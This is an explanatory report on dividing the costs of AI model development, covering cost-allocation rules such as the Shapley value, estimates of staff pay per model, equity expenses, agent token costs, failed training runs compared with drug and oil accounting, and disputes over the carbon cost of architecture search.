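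### The stand-alone test

Young calls another requirement the stand-alone cost test. No group of models should have a combined charge higher than it would have cost without the others:

sum of the charges in group S ≤ c(S), for every group S

When parties share a cost voluntarily, no party or group of parties will accept a charge higher than what it would pay on its own. This idea dates back at least to the 1930s, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency, had to divide the cost of its dams among navigation, flood control and electric power. *Airport Problems* (2014) applies the same limit to each airline. The reasoning doesn't apply to a lab's models themselves, but it may apply to a business unit or outside partner that pays for one of them and could withdraw.

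All four divisions of the invented lab's research pass:

| $ million | Limit | Equal | Proportional | First user | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 27 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 210 | 90 | 81 | 120 | 90 |
| C | 270 | 90 | 162 | 60 | 150 |
| A and B | 210 | 180 | 108 | 210 | 120 |
| A and C | 270 | 180 | 189 | 150 | 180 |
| B and C | 270 | 180 | 243 | 180 | 240 |

The equal split and the proportional rule pass only because of the numbers in this example. If the research that all three models use had cost $60 million and the research for B and C $150 million, an equal split would still charge A $90 million, $30 million over its limit. The proportional rule passes because the models with larger final runs also use more research. If the final runs of A and C were swapped, the rule would charge A $162 million against a limit of $90 million.

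An equal split also fails if the lab puts the final runs into the pool. Each model would be charged a third of $370 million, or $123 million, but A would have cost only $100 million alone. Under the Shapley value, each model's total is the same whether or not the final runs are in the pool.

The first-user rule and the Shapley value never charge a group of models more than the cost of the research its members need, because both rules charge each piece of research only to models that use it. This holds no matter which models use which pieces.

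The Shapley value can charge some participants more together than they would pay on their own. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) compared several methods for sharing the cost of a water system in southern Sweden. The 1985 book lists the charges for six groups of municipalities. Under the Shapley value, three of the groups would together pay 27.69 million crowns, although they could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million. Connecting a group sometimes cost more when the system was larger. The group labelled L added 4.30 million crowns to the cost of a system for two other groups, but 7.11 million to the cost of a system for those two and another two. The Shapley value could similarly overcharge some of a lab's models if a shared tool became much harder to build with each extra model it had to support.

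The limits in the table also assume that a lab making only A would have spent the full $90 million on research, which is doubtful. Young defines the stand-alone cost as the least cost of serving a group by the most efficient means, and few labs would spend $90 million preparing for a $10 million run. The stand-alone test is therefore only as reliable as the lab's estimate of what it would have done otherwise. If $20 million of simpler research would have been enough, all four charges to A in the table are too high, and recalculating the Shapley value with that figure lowers A's research charge to $6.7 million.

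### What the lab would save by not making a model

Incremental cost is the amount the lab would have saved by never making a particular model:

incremental cost of a model = total cost − cost of making only the others

If the lab had not trained A, it would have saved only the $10 million cost of A's final run, because B and C need the first $90 million of research anyway. Not training B would have saved $30 million, because C needs all the research that B uses. Not training C would have saved $120 million, half of it in research costs.

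The models' incremental costs add up to $160 million, but the lab spent $370 million. The other $210 million went to research that more than one model uses. Dropping any single model wouldn't save that money, so no model's incremental cost includes it. Attribution adds up to more than the lab spent, with $100 million for A, $240 million for B and $330 million for C, or $670 million in all.

Incremental cost is still the right figure for deciding whether to make a model. If A would bring in $50 million, making it leaves the lab $40 million better off. Under an equal split, A appears to lose $50 million, but if a manager cancelled it for that reason, the same research cost would be divided between B and C alone. Biddle and Steinberg, in their chapter of Young's book, quote the economist George Stigler's warning that it is irrational to let an allocation of common costs affect how much a firm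 produces.

The lab has to check groups of models as well as single ones. Suppose models A, B and C would bring in $50 million, $50 million and $160 million. Each would earn more than its incremental cost, but the lab would lose $110 million by making all three. B and C together would bring in $210 million, but the lab would save $270 million by making neither. A alone would still lose $50 million, so the lab would do best to cancel the whole programme.

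Young shows that a test based on incremental cost is equivalent to the stand-alone test when the charges cover the full cost. If A and B together pay no more than their stand-alone research cost of $210 million, C must pay at least the remaining $60 million, which is its incremental research cost.

### Thomas's objection

The accounting researcher Arthur Thomas thought no method could settle such questions. In two studies, from 1969 and 1974, he concluded that the allocations in financial accounting are arbitrary and "incorrigible", which Callen explains as meaning that nothing in the outside world can verify or refute them. Eckel, in a 1976 reply, reports that Thomas wanted accountants to stop making these allocations.

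Thomas starts from the fact that a firm's assets work together. To justify a particular division, an accountant would have to know how much each asset contributed separately. When assets interact, they have no separate contributions, so the facts support every division that adds up to the total equally well. In the invented lab, someone could check whether A was trained on the shared text collection and what the collection cost, but no test could show whether A's proper share of that cost is $30 million or $90 million, because the models and the bank balance would be the same either way.

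Thomas used the term "range of ambiguity" for how far a charge can move when the method changes. Across the four rules, full cost varies by $63 million for A, $39 million for B and $102 million for C. Across all divisions that pass the stand-alone test, A's full cost can be anything from its incremental cost of $10 million to its stand-alone cost of $100 million.

Such ranges can affect how managers judge a product. Biddle and Steinberg describe a 1968 study in which Mautz and Skousen recalculated the results of six diversified firms and found that changing the method could change the ranking of their divisions. The ranking of models in the invented lab would also change if each model earned $130 million. C would show a profit of $10 million under the first-user rule and a loss of $80 million under the Shapley value.

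Callen replies to Thomas that only one method satisfies a few reasonable axioms. For example, if accountants accept that projects with the same costs and revenues should have the same depreciation, along with two other conditions, they have to use the Shapley value. This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of method is arbitrary, but it doesn't answer the charge that allocations are incorrigible, meaning that nobody can check them against outside facts. Callen starts with that meaning but ends by calling the Shapley value corrigible because it alone satisfies the axioms. A lab could accept every axiom and still be unable to observe that A cost $40 million.

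Young suggests judging a fairness principle by whether people with different interests would voluntarily agree to use it, and accepts that no method suits every case. Young considers the Shapley value uniquely desirable when adding a model always costs less in a larger group, as it does in the invented lab.

People can still reasonably reject an axiom such as symmetry, which charges A and C $30 million each for the common research although C's final run is six times as large. Biddle and Steinberg note that Shapley later proposed a weighted version of his rule. If the lab splits each piece of research among its users in proportion to their final runs, the research charges are $9 million for A, $67 million for B and $194 million for C. A's full cost is then $19 million, well below its cost under any of the four basic rules. This division also passes the stand-alone test, and a team working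 on a small model might well think it fairer.

The other main reply is that an allocation can be useful without being true. Thomas accepted that an allocation unsuited to general purposes might be highly useful for a specific one. Eckel agreed that incorrigibility was the underlying problem, but argued that accountants could redefine income so that one method met its objectives better than any other, instead of giving up allocation. Lane and Willett later argued that depreciation can work as a statistical estimate that smooths earnings over time. Their argument is more relevant to spreading the cost of chips over several years than to dividing research costs among models. Grinyer and Kouhy, in *Matching and incorrigibility*, still describe the problem as unresolved.

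*Insulating vs. Non Insulating Cost Allocations* notes that firms regularly charge divisions for shared costs that their managers can't control, to encourage efficient use, although textbooks often advise against it. Fremgen and Liao's 1981 survey of 123 large diversified companies, summarised by Biddle and Steinberg, found that more than 80% allocated such costs. The most common reason was to remind managers that the costs exist and that profits have to cover them.

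Thomas seems right that no fact about the lab makes one of these charges the correct one. That is a good reason not to publish A's $40 million as a measurement, but a weaker reason to stop allocating costs, because a lab may need a rule for sharing a bill even if several would be acceptable.

### Which rule to use

The choice depends mainly on what the person asking wants to know and what records the lab has.

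| Question | Suitable figure | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| What would the lab have saved by not making this model? | Incremental cost | $10 million |
| What would it have cost to make only this model? | Stand-alone cost | $100 million |
| What is this model's share of all spending, if the lab knows which research it used? | Final run plus Shapley value | $40 million |
| What is its share if the lab doesn't know? | Final run plus proportional share | $37 million |

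Of the four questions raised earlier, the cost of copying a model is closest to stand-alone cost, minus whatever the rival can skip.

The first-user rule suits cash budgets, because someone has to approve the money when the research starts. It's a poor guide to profit because it makes early models look expensive, and it also gives each team a reason to wait for another to go first. An equal split is reasonable when the models are similar in size and use mostly the same research. It is also easy to administer, which may matter more than precision if the sums are small.

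Any of these rules can do harm if teams treat the charge as a price. Zimmerman, in work that Biddle and Steinberg discuss, pointed out that charging for a university's shared telephone line can make sense because each caller delays others. The same reasoning applies to a crowded GPU cluster, but not to a finished network design, because B's use of the design leaves no less of it for C. Suppose B's team could do without the design but would lose $40 million in revenue. Under the Shapley value, avoiding the design would cut B's charge by $60 million, so B's accounts would improve by $20 million. The lab would be $40 million worse off, because it would lose the revenue and still have to pay for the design for C's use. It is safer to divide the cost of research after teams have chosen their methods than to charge them for using the research when they choose.

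### The records a lab needs

An equal split requires a lab's total research spending and a list of its models. The proportional rule also requires the cost of each final run, which most labs can take from their cluster logs. The first-user rule and the Shapley value require much more data, because the lab has to match each piece of research to the models that used it.

In practice, the lab would label each research project and record the GPU-hours and staff time spent on it. For each model, it would list the data sets, code versions and training methods used, with links to the experiments behind them. Dates show which model came first. Negative results are harder to trace. An ablation that ruled out a bad idea may have saved B and C a great deal of money without leaving a trace in their code, so the team has to record the decision when it makes it.

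Mistakes in these records can matter as much as the choice of rule. If A also used the $120 million of research recorded for B and C, its Shapley charge would rise from $30 million to $70 million and its full cost from $40 million to $80 million. The lab would also have to revise old charges whenever a later model turned out to use the same research.

The general form of the Shapley value requires far more cost estimates. Biddle and Steinberg point out that dividing a cost among ten divisions takes more than a thousand estimates, one for each possible group of divisions, while accounting records usually cover only the groups that actually existed. Splitting the cost of each piece of research among the models that use it avoids this problem, provided the research would have cost the same for any of them. If a lab making only model A would have done simpler research, someone has to estimate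 what that research would have cost.

The teams best placed to fill the gaps are often those whose charges depend on the answers. In another chapter of the book, Groves considers a service that every division can use, where central management doesn't know how much each division values it. He proved that no method can recover the exact cost and also lead every division to report that value honestly so that the firm buys the right amount. A lab can reduce the problem by checking code and training logs for evidence of use before it asks team leaders what their models relied on.

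## Dividing researchers' pay among models

Cluster logs record which job used which chips, but few records show which model a researcher was working on, and outsiders have even less information. Cottier and colleagues have published the only detailed method for estimating staff cost per model. They applied it to GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, all of which are now old models.

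### Estimating pay from a list of names

Cottier and colleagues start with the people listed as contributors in a model's research paper:

staff cost = contributors × share of working time × annual pay × years of development

The estimate covers work from the first experiments to publication. For every model except Gemini, it assumes that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of their working time on the project, with a median of 20%. The pay figures are based on data from two salary websites. They combine a base salary of $140,000 to $160,000, a further 25–40% of that salary for taxes and benefits, and equity worth $35,000 to $490,000 a year, for a median total of $330,000. The estimate includes the project's researchers, engineers and managers but excludes operations and data-centre staff.

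GPT-4's paper lists 284 contributors. If each spent 20% of their time on the model, they would amount to about 57 full-time workers and cost $19 million for each year of development. The cost would be $4.7 million a year at 5% and $75 million at 80%.

Even the estimate of 57 full-time workers may be too low. The simulation uses log-normal distributions, whose long upper tail makes the average share higher than the median. With this range, the average is about 28%. If the simulation draws a separate share for each person, the 284 contributors amount to about 81 full-time workers.

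Leaving out equity lowers the staff share of development cost from the 29–49% given earlier to 19–33%, although one passage of the paper gives 21% as the lower end. Cottier and colleagues warn against applying these shares to later models and want more data before recommending the method as a default.

### Where the list misleads

GPT-3's paper lists 25 contributors and Gemini's lists 941. The length of a list depends on the lab's policy on credit as well as how many people did the work. Gemini's list includes 428 people whose role is given as "Contributors", and Cottier and colleagues assume they spent a median of about 1% of their working time on the model. That adds the equivalent of about four full-time workers, or $1.4 million a year at median pay. At the 20% assumed for the other models, the same people would add 86 workers and $28 million a year.

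Gemini has the highest staff share of the four models, at 49%, which Cottier and colleagues consider unusually high. They suspect that even 1% is too much for those 428 people. Google also pays less for its own TPUs than it would for other companies' chips, which raises the staff share of the total.

The method estimates one model at a time, so the shares assigned to someone who works on several can add up to more than 100%. An engineer listed for three models at 40% each would account for 120% of a year's work. A lab dividing its actual payroll can limit each person to 100%, but outsiders can't do this from separate papers.

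Lists are also unreliable for people whose work supports every project. A research director who oversees six models might appear on all six lists or on none. The same is true of engineers who write the cluster's job scheduler. Published lists leave out people whose projects failed and never led to a paper.

### Time sheets, headcount and project length

A lab with access to its own records can divide researchers' pay in several ways. Suppose 200 researchers work on models X, Y and Z, and the lab pays them $60 million in a year, or $25,000 per person per month.

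| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on the contributor list | 80 | 140 | 180 |
| Length of project in months | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Person-months on time sheets | 240 | 600 | 960 |

Many people appear on more than one list. The time sheets also show 600 person-months of management, cluster software and general research, which cost $15 million. Dividing that in proportion to the time spent directly on each model completes the last row of the next table:

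| Basis for dividing $60 million | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | $12 million | $21 million | $27 million |
| Project length | $25 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| Headcount × length | $16 million | $16 million | $28 million |
| Time sheets | $8 million | $20 million | $32 million |

Project length is the worst guide, because X took a long time but needed few people. Headcount is better, but it counts someone who helped for a week the same as someone who stayed throughout. Multiplying headcount by project length is close to Cottier and colleagues' method, which applies the same 20% to everyone. This multiplication assigns X twice as much pay as dividing pay by the time sheets would, because X's contributors spent only 30% of their time on it, while Y's and Z's spent about 70% on theirs.

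Time sheets are the best basis if people fill them in honestly and soon after doing the work. A monthly estimate from each person would be enough, as long as it has a category for work that isn't yet tied to any model. Without that category, people will assign exploratory research to whichever project is largest or has money left. Even with good time sheets, the lab still has to choose a rule for dividing the shared quarter of its payroll. An equal split of the $15 million would raise X's charge from $8 million to $11 million.

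For an outsider, headcount multiplied by length is usually the best available basis, and the result should come with a wide range.

### Equity

Equity causes most of the uncertainty about pay in Cottier and colleagues' method. The top of their range for equity is 14 times the bottom, while base salaries vary by only about 14%. They consider the estimates least reliable for small, young companies such as OpenAI in its early years, whose shares had no market price.

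Even when shares have a market price, that price can change after the work is done. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. An employee's 1,000 shares would have been worth $83,000 at the offer price and $97,170 at the close, although the employee had worked on the same models.

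US accounting rules mostly avoid this problem by fixing the expense at the award's value on the day the company grants it. But the expense can still appear long after the work. Anthropic pays staff partly in restricted stock units, which are conditional promises of shares. Most require four years of service, and they also depended on the company's registration for a public listing taking effect. Anthropic recorded no expense for these units through June 2026 because it didn't yet consider the listing probable, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

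Anthropic's offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic 2026), so the catch-up expense for past work falls in the fourth quarter. If the offering had closed on 30 June, the company would have recorded $2.9 billion at once for work already done and another $23.7 billion over the next few years. If it divided the fourth quarter's staff expense among the models it was then developing, it would charge those models for work on their predecessors.

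A lab can spread each equity award over the months of service that earn it. Suppose a researcher's award is worth $400,000 when granted and vests over four years, and the researcher spends six months on one model. The lab charges that model $50,000, regardless of later changes in the share price or when the expense appears in the accounts. Reporting staff cost both with and without equity, as Cottier and colleagues do, makes it easier to compare labs that pay in different ways.

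The pay figures from 2024 are far too low for Anthropic today. NDTV Profit reports $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, excluding the restricted stock units. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, up about 170% in a year. Dividing annualized stock-based pay by that headcount gives about $830,000 per employee, which is probably an underestimate because the average headcount in the first half was probably smaller. The median equity in Cottier and colleagues' method is about $130,000. A few large awards may account for much of Anthropic's average, but a current estimate that used the old pay range would still leave out much of the pay.

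### Staff and compute in company accounts

Company accounts avoid the guesswork about individual contributors, but they seldom separate researchers from other staff. Epoch AI compiled the spending of three companies in 2025:

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
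| Staff | Included in "other" | 15% | 23% |
| Other | 30% | 27% | 15% |

For every dollar of R&D compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents. For each of the four older models, staff cost at least 41 cents per dollar of hardware and energy, even though those estimates exclude sales and administrative staff. Lower pay in China may explain some of the gap, so the gap isn't good evidence that research has become less labour-intensive.

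The Anthropic column uses figures that The Information reported in December 2025. Total expenses were $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for compute to serve users. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else. Anthropic's prospectus has since provided better totals. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue and operating losses, which add up to total expenses. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure for 2025 compute.

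| Anthropic, $ billion | 2025, Epoch AI | 2025, from prospectus | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | 9.7 | 12.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute | 6.8 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Everything else | 2.9 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Stock-based pay within "everything else" | Unknown | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The total for 2025 includes $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. Adding the settlement and the stock-based pay to Epoch AI's $9.7 billion gives $12.4 billion, close to the total from the prospectus, so the earlier projection probably left both out.

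The $8.0 billion for the first half of 2026 also covers far more than staff pay. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that about $3 billion went to marketing and to partners that resell Claude. That leaves roughly $5 billion for other staff and overheads, compared with at least $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal use. If all of the $5 billion were pay, it would be a little under half of pay and compute combined. The true share could be much lower, although including the missing expense for restricted stock units would raise it.

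One-off charges can also distort the remainder. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme in the third quarter. Subtracting the $9.9 billion of compute from that quarter's total expenses of $17.5 billion leaves $7.6 billion, and the donation charge is more than a quarter of that. Treating the whole remainder as researchers' pay would therefore include the donation charge in the models' costs.

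### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now do some of the work that researchers and engineers used to do, but running them is a compute cost. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, OpenAI's researchers each spend about $600 a day on AI tokens, and some spend more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, nearly half of the $330,000 median pay in Cottier and colleagues' method. Spending $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million a year.

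The cost to OpenAI depends on how it prices those tokens. If $600 is the price a customer would pay, the chips and electricity probably cost much less. Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and at that rate $600 of tokens would cost $90 to produce. But Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic doesn't have enough compute to meet demand. When a lab is turning customers away, internal use costs it the revenue it could have earned from them, so a figure closer to $600 is better for deciding whether an agent is worth running.

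Token prices also change quickly. ITPro cites an index in which the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents by early September. A lab that records only dollars could think its agents were doing half as much work when they were using the same number of tokens, so it needs to record tokens too.

Replacing people with agents changes the split between staff and compute even if the project stays the same. Suppose ten researchers cost $3.3 million a year and run $3 million of experiments, so staff account for 52% of the cost. If agents costing $500,000 replace four of them, staff pay falls to about $2 million, or 36% of a smaller total. Agents are therefore better listed separately from both pay and experiments. Outsiders who add agent costs to Anthropic's R&D expense would count them twice, because that expense already includes its internal use of Claude.

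Agents make some of the record-keeping easier. A lab can label each session with its project and task at the start and count the tokens automatically, so nobody has to fill in a time sheet from memory. Even with these records, the lab still has to decide how to divide the cost of an agent that spends a week improving software that every model uses.

Output is a less useful basis for dividing pay. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures cover only code, but research also includes work such as choosing which experiment to run, which may take a researcher a week and produce no code. OpenAI expects research progress to be slower than such figures suggest,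 because research has many other bottlenecks.

Token counts are also a poor way to divide the pay of the people who direct the agents. OpenAI's researchers often run several sessions at once. A researcher might spend most of a day thinking about a design for one model while an agent uses millions of tokens cleaning data for another. Most of the researcher's pay for that day should be charged to the first model, and the agent's cost to the second.

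## Paying for failed runs and for methods that later models reuse

Labs also spend pay and chip time on training runs that they later abandon. To include those failures in the cost of the models it releases, a lab can use a simple rule:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose each attempt costs $40 million and the lab abandons one in four. Four attempts then cost $160 million and produce three released models, so each released model costs about $53 million, or $40 million ÷ 0.75.

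The rule assumes that an abandoned run costs as much as a finished one, but engineers monitor runs and can stop them early. If they stop the failed run halfway, the four attempts cost $140 million, or $47 million per model.

The chance of success is harder to estimate because a lab makes only a few very large runs. For example, one failure in four attempts is statistically compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 80%.

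### How drug companies count failures

Drug developers have much better data on failure, and researchers have used it to estimate the cost of each approved drug. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, apply the rule to each stage of development, dividing the cost of the stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market.

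Work before human trials costs $11.8 million per drug, for example, and only 8.5% of candidates at that stage are eventually approved, so this work costs about $139 million per approved drug. Including failures raises the average cost across all stages from $173 million to $516 million. Dividing $173 million by 8.5% would give about $2 billion, which is far too high because most candidates fail before the expensive trials. An AI lab that screens ideas in small, cheap runs should also calculate the cost of failure stage by stage.

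Sertkaya and colleagues then add the cost of capital, the return the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. At their rate of 11% a year, this raises the average to $879 million. Their typical drug takes nearly ten years to reach approval, so a dollar spent on the first day counts as almost $3 by then. A dollar spent one year before a model's release counts as only about $1.12, so the cost of capital matters much less for AI.

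In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) give the best-known estimate, which is higher: $1.4 billion per approved drug, or $2.6 billion including the cost of capital at 10.5% a year. They surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs and linked the costs of abandoned compounds to those of approved ones. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* reports that critics object that the companies supplied their own cost figures and could choose whether to take part.

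Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, used public company filings and trial records instead. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, they estimated a median cost of $150 million before adjustments and $708 million after accounting for the cost of capital and failures. The adjusted mean was $1.31 billion, and excluding two drugs lowered it by about a quarter.

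| $ million per approved drug | Direct cost | With failures | With failures and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues, mean | – | 1,395 | 2,558 |
| Sertkaya and colleagues, mean | 173 | 516 | 879 |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean | 369 | – | 1,310 |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median | 150 | – | 708 |

The rows are in dollars from different years, but inflation explains little of the gap. An average for AI models would be at least as skewed, because one run can dominate a lab's spending, as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI.

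The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. First, a regulator decides whether a drug succeeds, but a lab decides for itself whether to release a model, so it could raise its success rate by releasing a disappointing model as a cheaper product. Second, a failed drug usually leaves only knowledge for the next one, while an abandoned model can also leave data, code and a partly trained network. If the lab in the example could reuse $15 million of work from its failed $40 million run, it would have only $145 million to divide among the three released models, or about $48 million each.

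### How oil companies count dry wells

Oil and gas companies can choose between two methods of accounting for dry exploratory wells. Under the successful efforts method, a company expenses the cost of a dry well immediately and records only productive wells as assets. Under the full cost method, it also records the cost of dry wells as an asset and charges that cost against later production.

AccountingTools' *Successful efforts method definition* gives an example of two wells, one that finds oil and costs $2 million and one that finds none and costs $1.5 million. Under the successful efforts method, the $2 million is recorded as an asset and the $1.5 million as an immediate expense, while under the full cost method the whole $3.5 million is recorded as an asset.

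For the lab with four $40 million attempts, the methods work like this:

| $ million | Each released model | Separate loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful efforts | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Full cost | 53 | 0 | 160 |

Supporters of full cost argue that dry wells are a normal part of finding oil and that later discoveries make up for them. According to analysts at RBN Energy, large integrated companies generally preferred successful efforts, while small producers often preferred full cost because it kept a dry well from wiping out a year's earnings. US regulators eventually allowed both. GAO, the US government's audit office, noted in the 1970s that several studies had failed to show that either method was better in all circumstances.

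The main danger of the full cost method is that it can record failures as valuable assets. Regulators therefore impose a ceiling test, which limits the asset to an amount based on estimated future revenue. AccountingTools' *Full cost method definition* warns that the test can still delay the recognition of losses.

A lab would struggle to apply such a test. An oil company can estimate how many barrels remain in a field and spread its costs over them, but no one can similarly estimate the remaining revenue from a model that a rival might overtake next month. "Dry" is also the wrong word for many AI experiments. An ablation that rules out a bad setting has succeeded, even though the lab will never release the resulting model.

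One oil rule that does carry over well is the treatment of dry wells under successful efforts. A company keeps a dry well drilled to develop a known field in the cost of that field, and immediately expenses only dry exploratory wells. A lab could similarly keep a failed attempt at a proven recipe in the cost of the model and list failed attempts at new ideas separately. The full-cost figure of $53 million is more useful for setting next year's budget, though, because the lab will probably have to pay for failures again.

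### What a failed run leaves behind

If a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the lost time counts only toward the cost of that run, because no other model benefits from it. The 1.05 million GPU-hours for pre-training the larger Olmo 3 presumably already include such losses.

A run from which the lab learns something is closer to research. Its cost belongs with that of other experiments, and the lab can divide it among the models that use what it learned. In practice, failed runs and successful experiments are hard to separate. Morrison and colleagues found that development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, or 82%. The development figure includes searches for good settings, failed runs and ablations, but not the generation of synthetic data.

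Olmo 3 therefore has a multiplier of 5.6, which is far above the figure of about 2 from older projects and within the range of the company figures. For the institute's earlier models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) put development's impact at about 50% of training's, a multiplier of 1.5. Morrison and colleagues now say the earlier result was that development roughly equaled final training, a multiplier of about 2. Either way, 2 is probably too low for a modern project that develops its own recipe.

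The proportion varies widely between stages:

| Olmo 3 stage | Development share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 97.5% | 40 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 97.1% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91–93% | 11–14 |

The final runs in the later stages are small, so even modest experiments are much larger than they are. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in the overall share to the number of stages, since developers have to work out settings and data for each one. Pre-training alone involves one major development cycle, and Olmo 3 went through at least six.

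For very small models, the multiplier can be enormous. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of a language-analysis model that one of them had helped build. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours and cost $52 to $175 at cloud prices. The whole project took 4,789 jobs and about 240,000 GPU-hours, and cost $103,000 to $350,000. The shortest jobs crashed after three minutes, but most of the others were tests of different settings. The team always expected to keep only one result, so it would be misleading to count the other 4,788 jobs as failures and report a success rate of 0.02%.

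Sometimes a lab uses a model to train others but never releases it. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth as the teacher of two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, which it released at the time. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Meta's head of generative AI said Behemoth was still in training. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the release had slipped from April to an unspecified date in the autumn. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release.

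The researcher Glenn Lockwood writes that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly, and SemiAnalysis was already calling it a failure in July 2025. Meta had not confirmed a cancellation by March 2026, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Even so, Behemoth had already been used to teach another model. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes the method as codistillation, in which the student learns from the teacher while the teacher is still training.

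A rough calculation shows how much it matters how a lab accounts for the teacher's cost. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, and Lockwood puts its training data at more than 30 trillion tokens. If Meta completed that training, it took at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $73 million on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour. Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token. If each trained on the same amount of text, its own run would have cost about $4 million.

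| $ million | Scout | Maverick | Separate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth as a failed run | 4 | 4 | 73 |
| Behemoth divided equally | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Behemoth attributed in full to each | 77 | 77 | – |

Epoch AI points out that distillation involves paying to train the teacher and the student, and also to run the teacher to produce the outputs the student learns from. Making predictions takes about a third as many operations as training, so running a finished Behemoth over the same text would cost another $24 million. Codistillation can avoid much of this cost because the teacher already makes those predictions during its own training.

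Charging the students the whole $73 million seems too much, because Meta intended to release Behemoth and any training after the students were finished couldn't have helped them. Under the stand-alone test from earlier, the students also shouldn't be charged more than the cost of the cheapest teacher that would have worked as well. Charging them up to that limit and recording the rest as a failed run would be a reasonable compromise, but only Meta has the records to do it.

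### The dispute over architecture search

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues also estimated the cost of a search by Google researchers for a better network design. A program had trained and compared about 15,000 variations of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The best one became known as the Evolved Transformer.

Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would emit 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. Renting the GPUs would cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million.

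Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), a group that included the designers of the search, published a correction in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. With access to Google's own records, they put the emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower. Most of the error came from one misunderstanding. Strubell and colleagues assumed that Google had trained a full-size model at every step, but the search used a smaller model, which reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and processed an eighth as much data at a time. These two differences made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Google's more efficient chips and data centre accounted for the remaining factor of about 5.

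| | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 2.2 million GPU-hours | 32,633 TPU-hours |
| Energy | 656 MWh | 7.5 MWh |
| Emissions | 284 tons | 3.2 tons |

TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Strubell and colleagues had also published an estimate for TPUs, of 32,623 hours of chip time and $44,000 to $147,000. The chip time almost exactly matches Google's records. They put the cost at roughly the top of that range, $150,000 or more, when they noted that the search had gained only 0.1 points on a standard measure of translation quality. But the five-cars figure came from the GPU estimate, which was wrong by a wide margin.

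The search used less compute on weak candidates by stopping them early. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates didn't get past the first check. Training the same number of models without such checks would have taken 3.6 billion steps instead of 979 million.

Patterson and colleagues also objected to how people used the number. They argued that a lab searches once for each combination of problem and range of designs, then reuses the result. They compared the search to using supercomputer simulations to design an efficient light bulb. In their view, it would be a mistake to add all the energy used by the simulations to every bulb's total, and the bulbs might save more energy than the simulations used.

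Their main evidence is Meena, a Google chatbot built on the Evolved Transformer. They estimated that the design saved 48.5 tons of emissions in Meena's training, about 15 times what the search had emitted. That estimate may be too high, because in their own translation test the new design used 25% less energy than the old one for the same accuracy. A 25% saving on Meena would be about 32 tons, which is still ten times the emissions of the search.

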